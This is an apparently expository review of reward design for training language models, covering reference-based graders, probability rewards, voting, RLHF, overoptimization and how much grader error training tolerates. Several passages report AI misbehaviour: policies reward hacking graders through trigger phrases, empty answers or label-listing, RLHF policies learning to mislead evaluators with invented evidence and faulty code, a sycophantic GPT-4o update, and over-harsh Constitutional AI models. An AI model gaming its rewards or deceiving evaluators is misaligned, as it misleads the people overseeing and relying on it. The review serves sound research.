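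*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes short biographies checkable by looking up their claims. Looking up every claim is slow, so the paper trains a second language model, the critic, to pick one claim in each biography that is probably wrong. A separate checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the biography gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. A good enough critic will find an error whenever there is one, which makes checking the other claims unnecessary. The reward depends on the checker's result, and the critic only chooses which claim to check.

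The results below are for a policy with 8 billion parameters writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training method | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Lookups during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model scores the whole text | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Checker looks up every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
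| Checker looks up the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The methods that looked claims up removed at least two-thirds of the errors, while the reward model removed about a quarter. The comparison favours the lookup methods because the test measured what their checker had rewarded, whereas the reward model judged quality in general. The check also rewards only accuracy, not choosing the important facts or writing about them well, so a policy could do very well by listing true trivia.

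### Comparing an answer with a trusted one

The most direct way to make a task checkable is to give the grader a reference answer. RLVR already does this in mathematics, but a program that compares text rejects many right answers. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a physics problem whose reference answer is 4.9 J. A rule-based checker rejected 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount of work in different units. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and decide whether the two answers match.

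Rules can't check a large share of ordinary exam questions. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had answers simple enough for a rule to check. They took Chinese college-level questions in subjects such as law, medicine and economics and removed the wrong options, so that the model being trained had to write its own answer. They kept the expert's answer as the reference. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0% on held-out questions, and a general-purpose model ten times larger scored 22.6%.

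With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the policy scored 30.8% after training on 20,000 questions and 35.0% after training on 100,000. When the reward instead came from a rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference text, the score fell from 26.2% to 16.9% as the training data grew. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), also reports that the method generalizes to seven other benchmarks.

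The model whose judgments trained the grader also marked the final test, so the test could miss any error the two share. That model agreed closely with GPT-4o when both had the reference answer, which makes a large shared error less likely. But a grader with a reference answer can still accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the grader tended to accept such openings as correct answers.

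This method applies to fewer kinds of task than its range of subjects may suggest. Law has many soft tasks, but a law exam question with an agreed answer isn't one of them. The method suits a diagnosis, where doctors can name the same condition in different words, but not an essay, because a better essay may share almost nothing with the reference. Treatment plans fall somewhere in between, since several different plans may be sound.

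Selecting the questions narrows the range further. Ma and colleagues started with about 5 million entries from the web and ended with about 230,000 questions, partly because they kept only those with short answers that a grader could clearly check. They also dropped every question that Google's Gemini got wrong in all eight attempts, which removes sound questions that are too hard for Gemini along with faulty ones.

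### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

With a reference answer, a developer can do without a grader altogether. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reads a question and writes out its reasoning. The training program discards the policy's own answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and measures how probable the policy finds it:

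R = π(y\* | x, z)

Here x is the question, z is the reasoning, y\* is the reference answer and π is the probability the policy assigns.

The formula follows from ordinary RLVR if exactly one string of text counts as correct. Suppose that, after a given line of reasoning, the policy would answer "6" 70% of the time, and 6 is right. A program that marks one sampled answer gives a reward of 1 70% of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time, which is the same on average but less noisy.

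Training then makes reasoning that scored above its group's average more likely. It also makes the reference answer more likely after each piece of reasoning, in proportion to that reasoning's reward. Earlier methods of this type reinforced the reference answer equally after good and bad reasoning. If the policy had reasoned its way to 7 apples and the reference answer was 6, those methods would still have trained it to write 6 after that reasoning.

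On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training the same model with the grader from Ma and colleagues raised it to 65.9%. The two methods were level at 1.7 billion parameters. A model trained without any mathematics also improved at mathematics, which supports Amodei's claim that such abilities carry over to other tasks. But the training tasks and the mathematics tasks both had known answers, so the result provides little evidence about essays.

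Zhou and colleagues trained only on reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one unlikely word can ruin the score of a long answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the average instead. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but only moves the average from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so the policy earns a reward only for what its reasoning adds:

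R = (average token probability with reasoning) − (average without reasoning), limited to the range 0 to 1

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four tests of general reasoning rose from 44.9% to 56.1% with the probability reward. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the reward, since training on the same questions with a rule-based checker gave 54.7%. The probability reward had a larger advantage with a Llama model, which reached 48.5% with it and 44.4% with the rule-based checker. In these experiments, VeriFree did slightly worse than the model trained with a grader, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the reverse, so small differences between these methods are weak evidence that one is better.

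The policy has no separate grader to fool, which is an advantage. But the reward still favours the reference's wording, and Gupta and Joshi note that it gives too little credit to correct paraphrases. The reward would also be a poor measure of reasoning when the reference is long. The policy predicts each word of the reference after seeing the words before it, so halfway through a reference essay, the next word's probability depends mostly on the essay so far rather than on the policy's reasoning. Like a grader with a reference, this method works much better for a diagnosis than for an essay.

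### Letting the policy's answers vote

If nobody has written a reference answer, the policy can supply one. It answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. The method needs only questions and a way to tell when two answers are the same.

Rewarding attempts that match the majority answer can work even when that answer is often wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose ten attempts at a problem all fail, with two giving the answer 15 and the other eight each giving a different answer. The label is 15, which is wrong, but the eight attempts with other answers correctly get no reward. The 92% figure is still less reassuring than it sounds, because on this problem training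 reinforces only the two wrongly rewarded attempts, each with an advantage of 2.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. Gupta and Joshi warn that the model may have seen that contest's problems before, which casts doubt on any of its results there. They also report that gains like this occur on small sets of questions. On large ones, every reward of this kind in one study eventually collapsed, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Training makes common answers more common, and nothing in the process can correct them when they are wrong.

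Voting therefore fails the third view's test, because the standard comes from inside the model. It also works for few soft tasks, because it needs answers that match. A policy could give the same diagnosis several times, but it would never write the same essay twice. If a developer used a grader to look for similar essays instead, voting would reward the most conventional one.

A few outside checks can repair much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. This is good evidence for the third view, since agreement alone could not prevent collapse but a modest amount of outside checking did.

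### Using real outcomes

Essays, advertisements and research papers have no reference answer, but a developer could reward them based on their effects. The reward could depend on the sales an advertisement brings in, the citations a paper receives, or whether a user acts on a chatbot's reply. In principle, this would work for almost anything people write for a purpose, without an expert or grader.

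Delay is the obvious problem. GRPO compares several answers to the same question within one training step, but citations take years to arrive, and nobody can publish 16 versions of a paper to see which does best. Chatbot replies are easier to compare, because a company can show different replies to different users. The outcome then depends on the user as well as the reply. If 52% of users would approve of one reply and 50% of another, the company would need about 5,000 ratings of each for the difference to reach two standard errors. Training can average out this noise over many questions, so it is manageable for a product with millions of users but a much bigger obstacle for research papers.

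More data won't fix a measure that people can game. Flattery can win approval, a misleading headline can attract clicks, and a provocative mistake can get citations. These outcomes are real, but they are only stand-ins for quality, and training would reward a model for raising them even when quality doesn't improve.

Outcomes are safer to use as rewards when the model's answer can't influence them. A developer could ask a model to forecast last year's election from older documents and grade the forecast immediately, as long as the result wasn't in the model's training text. Forecasting is therefore well suited to outcome-based rewards, but few soft tasks are like it. Will Brown's proposal for hindsight judgments is a compromise in which the grader considers the outcome but doesn't treat it as the whole reward.

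Published research on this signal appears to be thin. In a survey that runs to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi sort automatically calculated rewards into answer checkers, tests, model graders, votes and probabilities. They have no category for sales, citations or user behaviour.

### Translating the work into a formal language

A mathematician can make a proof checkable by writing it in Lean, a programming language with a small program that verifies every step. This requires a formal language that can express the problem and a person or model that can translate the problem into it.

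Mistakes usually enter when a question is translated into a formal statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original question. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five collections of formal problems, though the auditors had mechanical proof of only 398. Some statements were empty, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove.

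An imperfect translation can still be useful in training. One method that Gupta and Joshi review takes the policy's majority answer, has a model translate it into Lean, and accepts it only if a proof succeeds. About one in six accepted answers was wrong, but the trained model still averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained on the true answers.

Formalization works for tasks whose rules someone can write out in full, such as proofs and some software. It covers very little of a legal memo. A lawyer could formalize the dates and deadlines, but the memo often has to determine whether someone took "reasonable care", and the lawyer would have to answer that question before writing a formal definition.

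An exact check can also test the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. Someone had to notice the gap between reward and real performance before a stricter checker closed it.

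### Where the three views part

The third view overlaps with the optimists' view, because a grader with a reference answer is still a language model, and a physician's rubric is also a standard from outside the model. Both sides could also cite as support the gain that Gunjal and colleagues got from giving a rubric writer reference answers. They disagree about tasks that have no outside standard. Stories are the clearest case, and the human judgments that Motwani and colleagues collected on them suggest that the third view is too strict.

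Four questions separate the three views.

| Question | Graders will keep widening the range | Training will stall at the graders | Tasks must first be made checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much grading error can training tolerate? | A lot, if the grader usually picks the better answer | Little, because training finds and reinforces the errors | More when an outside standard limits what the grader can get wrong |
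| Are the gains from rubrics real? | Yes, and independent judges will confirm them | Some are at first, but then reward and quality separate | Only on points that a criterion can settle |
| Can developers repair graders in time? | Yes, with new criteria and better models | No, or only at too high a cost | Sometimes, but a better standard helps more |
| Does the method work at frontier scale? | Yes, because graders improve along with policies | Less well, because stronger policies find flaws sooner | Only where a check exists, however large the grader |

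Gupta and Joshi conclude that the number of grading errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. If so, optimists and sceptics can both cite sound experiments, because they are describing different kinds of error.

A better grader can apply a rubric's criteria more accurately, but it can't make up for criteria the rubric lacks. An experiment that measures only how accurately the grader applies the rubric therefore can't show whether the answers got better.

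There is less evidence on repair and scale. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that used training runs to test a defence against errors the policy can exploit, and each covered one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Any of the three views could therefore hold for small Qwen models but not for the largest systems.

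## What training on human preferences achieved before reasoning models

Developers were training the largest language models of their day on soft tasks several years before rubric rewards appeared. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and used its score as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model is also a learned grader, so how reliable its scores stayed during training is evidence about model graders.

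### From comparisons to a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. This is an early form of the optimists' first premise. A person watched two one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

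The reward model gives each clip a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of two gives it 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. If people disagree, the model learns a kind of average of their preferences, because the formula puts all responses on one scale.

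Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

Christiano and colleagues also ran tests in which a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons in place of people. The method worked badly when the program compared only clips from the start of training. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward and was not corrected as the policy's behaviour changed. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

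### Summaries and instructions

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences about 65% of the time.

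The reward included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = (reward model's score) − c × log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

The penalty discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are more reliable. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.02, making an answer 150 times as likely lowers its score by 0.1 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.1 points higher than another has a 52.5% chance of being the one people prefer, so even a small improvement in the score can outweigh a large change in an answer's probability.

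OpenAI then used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions in general. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. People who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned its trainers' tastes.

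It achieved this with a noisy grader. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose preferences they were trained on. This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that a grader can be useful without being very accurate.

But the model also learned some of the graders' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the graders followed instructions to reward expressions of uncertainty, and that the reward model learned to favour hedging.

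### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments of harm with a language model's judgments based on 16 written principles. This Anthropic experiment is the clearest forerunner of rubric rewards, and it had two stages:

1. A model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful content, criticized its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The developers then trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.
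2. That model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a second model chose the less harmful one, again using a randomly chosen principle. The developers combined about 183,000 of these choices with about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, trained one reward model on them, and used it for reinforcement learning.

In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human judgments of both qualities. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because the testers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections over evasive ones, whereas the older human judgments had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions rather than from using a model to apply them.

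The principles were much more general than the criteria in a modern rubric. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give, while a rubric criterion might be that the reply tells a parent to take a baby to hospital. In the second stage, the principles affected the policy only through the reward model, whereas a rubric grader scores the policy's answers directly.

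Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models could be too harsh, or could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the second model reasoned before choosing, it became almost certain of every choice. Training on those choices made the policy's answers more extreme, so the developers limited the stated confidence to between 40% and 60%.

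### When more training makes answers worse

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to maximize scores from the same reward model, optimizing some more than others. A little optimization improved the summaries. Much more optimization made them worse, and eventually people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly, a problem called overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using an experimental design that Liu and colleagues later followed. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the reference grader. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller grader and scored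 the results with the reference grader.

They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is than under the starting model. If every answer is 20 times more likely, the divergence is about 3. They used its square root, d, as the distance. For reinforcement learning, the reference grader's score, measured relative to the starting model, followed the formula

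R(d) = d(α − β log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the training grader picks one. The formula there was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. In both, α is the improvement per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly the grader's errors cancel that improvement. The paper attributes β mainly to answers becoming unlike those the grader learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a grader that learned this would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

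The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and quality falls back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times that value. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5. Reducing β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to d = 10.3. In the experiment, using a larger training grader had roughly this effect. α stayed about the same and β fell, so quality rose for longer and reached a higher peak.

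The drift penalty ended the improvement earlier, much as stopping training would have, and did not raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Replacing the grader looks more promising. If developers split the same distance among k newly trained reward models, the formula predicts an extra β × d × log k in quality. This assumes that each new reward model works as well near the current policy as the first did near the starting model. Even then, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of reward models.

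Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, and the larger one did not exploit the grader more, which counts against the sceptics. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down for models that can.

Quality rises and then falls even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall, and might have made it worse. More comparisons help, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't use their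 formulas to calculate how many more comparisons would delay the peak by a given amount.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In that experiment, the reference grader was correct by definition. People make mistakes, and a policy trained on their approval may learn to exploit those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could compare approval with correctness. Their policies, which had about 7 billion parameters, answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other.

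Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program. The last two columns cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
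| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained policies made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the policies gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

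The programming reward was meant to imitate human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. A grader can therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with one another and still teach a policy to mislead them. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. In a post the following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Trials with users had looked positive, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's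 behaviour was slightly off. The update included several other changes, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

### What carries over to model graders

RLHF made it possible to train models to summarize, follow instructions and adopt a suitable tone, but it used little training by later standards. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers, in 500 batches of 512. DeepSeek's first reasoning model trained on about 20 times as many. For the largest InstructGPT model, this stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The number of answers is only a rough guide to how much training changes a model, but these successes probably came before the point where further training against the grader stops improving quality. They show that an imperfect grader can improve performance on soft tasks, but not that soft tasks can benefit from as much training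 as mathematics.

Model graders probably have the same basic weakness. A general-purpose language model has learned from much more varied text than a reward model trained on one set of comparisons, so unfamiliar answers may mislead it less, and β in the formula might be smaller. But there is no reason to expect β to be zero, and Liu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with graders that scored answers without reasoning.

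A rubric can remove some of the biases that come from judging by general impression, such as a preference for length. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A criterion about a specific fact doesn't reward length directly, although a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria.

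A rubric can't prevent the failure in the programming experiment, where the two simplest tests worked like a rubric with too few criteria. The policy learned to write faulty code that people accepted, even though the program that ran the tests could mark every answer correctly. Fixing this would take more tests rather than a more accurate grader.

A reasoning grader could also catch errors that evaluators miss for lack of time. The reading evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they could easily miss an invented quotation. A language model can compare every quotation with the passage, but it has no such advantage when the answer depends on facts that neither the passage nor the model contains.

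Rubrics also reduce the labour needed to correct a flawed reward. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of human labour for their comparisons, whereas Bai and colleagues could change what they rewarded by rewriting a principle and having a model label the pairs again. But developers have to notice a problem before they can fix it, and neither Wen's evaluators nor the users in OpenAI's trials gave developers much warning.

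## How much grader error reinforcement learning can tolerate

Researchers use mathematics and programming to study how much grading error training can tolerate, because they can count the mistakes in those fields. They can corrupt a chosen share of the rewards, train a model on them, and measure its accuracy with the uncorrupted answer key.

A grader can accept a bad answer (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines the two rates:

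J = (share of good answers accepted) − (share of bad answers accepted)

A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader accepts bad answers more often than good ones.

### Error rates of answer checkers and unit tests

Rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with a known correct one, make many mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers the checkers accept are correct, but on average the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers.

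Many of the causes of grader error are trivial. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) traces 93% of one checker's failures to spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after a correct expression. Another checker allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. Overall, it accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one, but it accepted all of them when the right answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller.

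Unit tests usually err in the other direction, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured success fell by up to 28.9%. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker succeeded 28.5% of the time in finding a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests written by a language model, however, often rejected the correct repair.

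Model graders tend to accept too much. The figures below come from Gupta and Joshi, except for J, which is calculated from the other two columns. The reward model was tested on different questions.

| Grader | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
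| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

### Why the sign of J decides the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how random grader errors affect GRPO. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good.

Suppose the grader accepts a share a of good answers and a share b of bad ones, so that J = a − b. If a share p of the policy's answers are bad, the average reward is

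q = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A good answer earns a on average and a bad one earns b, so after GRPO's rescaling their expected advantages are:

good answer: (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ

bad answer: (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The gap between them is J/σ. Since σ is positive, the gap has the same sign as J. If J is above 0, training makes good answers more common. If J is 0, the policy drifts, and if J is below 0, training makes bad answers more common until they dominate.

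Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the unit tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems. Each result is an average of five runs.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
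| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The last row shows that a small bias can ruin a policy when training repeats it for 1,410 steps. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse, since answers that exceeded it scored zero even if they were on the right track.

The paper claims that noise changes the "rate, not fate" of learning, so a policy trained with a noisy grader should eventually catch up. The experiment was too short to show this. By the paper's own theory, the claim is also false if training penalizes drift from the starting model, as much training does. The policy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty. A noisier grader has a smaller J, which weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy ends up worse however long training lasts.

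### A grader whose rewards are mostly wrong

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6, and the policy solves a problem 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct, and the grader accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 294 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 6% of the 312 rewarded answers are correct.

Training still pushes the model toward correct answers. With q at 0.312 and σ at 0.463, a correct answer has an expected advantage of 1.27 and a wrong one −0.03. Wrong answers receive most of the reward because there are so many of them, but each one is less likely to get it than a correct answer is.

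But learning starts slowly, at about 18% of full speed, because the gap is 1.3 with this grader and would be 7.1 with a perfect one. Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their estimate leaves out the effect of errors on σ, but it is about right for problems of medium difficulty. Once the policy solves this problem half the time, learning runs at 61% of full speed, which is close to J.

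False positives cause most of the harm on hard problems. A grader that accepted no bad answers and rejected 40% of good ones would also have a J of 0.6, but learning would start at 77% of full speed. This asymmetry may explain why the two runs with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. The paper links that gap to how fast the last errors disappear late in training, but according to its formulas for that stage, the run that did worse should have done better. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found the same asymmetry with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives, and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

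All of this holds on average. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 answers has a 72% chance of containing no correct one. A perfect grader would then give all 16 a zero and leave the policy unchanged. The noisy grader would reward about five of them and push the policy towards wrong answers. These pushes cancel out over many groups, provided the errors are random.

### One wrong pattern that always passes

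The derivation assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose the grader always accepts answers that open with a certain phrase, and one wrong answer in 1,000 does. J barely changes, from 0.600 to 0.599. But an answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer gets 0.9 on average. At the start, the expected advantage is 1.48 for an answer with the phrase and 1.27 for a correct answer.

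Correct answers and wrong answers containing the phrase both become more common at the expense of other wrong answers. Correct answers may well lead at first, because the policy starts out writing more of them. But even if almost all answers become correct, the average reward is then about 0.9, so a correct answer has an expected advantage of roughly 0, while one with the phrase has an advantage of 0.33. Given enough training and no penalty for drift, answers with the phrase therefore displace the correct ones.

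J eventually turns negative, once about 86% of the remaining wrong answers contain the phrase. Developers can therefore use it as a warning, but only if they keep measuring it on the policy's current answers.

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Their best evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the share of problems solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it accepted any answer beginning with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the calculation above, since a correct answer then earns more reward on average.

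Model graders can be fooled even when nobody has planted triggers in them. GPT-4o accepted meaningless answers, such as a lone colon or a stock opening line, 14.6% of the time on average, and Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs against a yes-or-no grader collapsed on a set of mathematics problems. Most of the collapsed policies were submitting empty answers within about 170 steps.

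### Why the injected-error studies seem to conflict

Papers on this subject have titles that contradict each other. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the most striking claim of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on half the questions.

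J accounts for both results. When 40% of the rewards are reversed, the grader accepts 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so J is 0.2. Reversing half of the rewards brings J to 0.

But MATH-500 was a weak test of what the policy had learned from the rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the policy went over its reasoning so many times that it ran out of room to answer. The policy evidently could make most of the climb from 5% without information about which answers were right, so the 72.0% is weaker evidence about noisy rewards than it seems.

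Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead corrupted the answer key by replacing right answers with mistakes made by the model they were about to train. On each affected question, a checker using this key rejects every correct answer and accepts one mistake that the model already tends to make. J on that question is negative, and the checker makes the same error every time.

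When every label was wrong, the policy finished 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on clean labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels, because its own mistakes were easy to reproduce. A developer watching the reward would have thought the wrong labels were working better.

However, "destructive" is a strong word for the effect of lower error rates. When 10% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the same kind of wrong label and found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. Its Qwen models kept some gains on mathematics and science even at 70%. The two papers differ about heavy corruption, but at moderate rates they differ more in how they describe the loss than in how large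 they found it to be.

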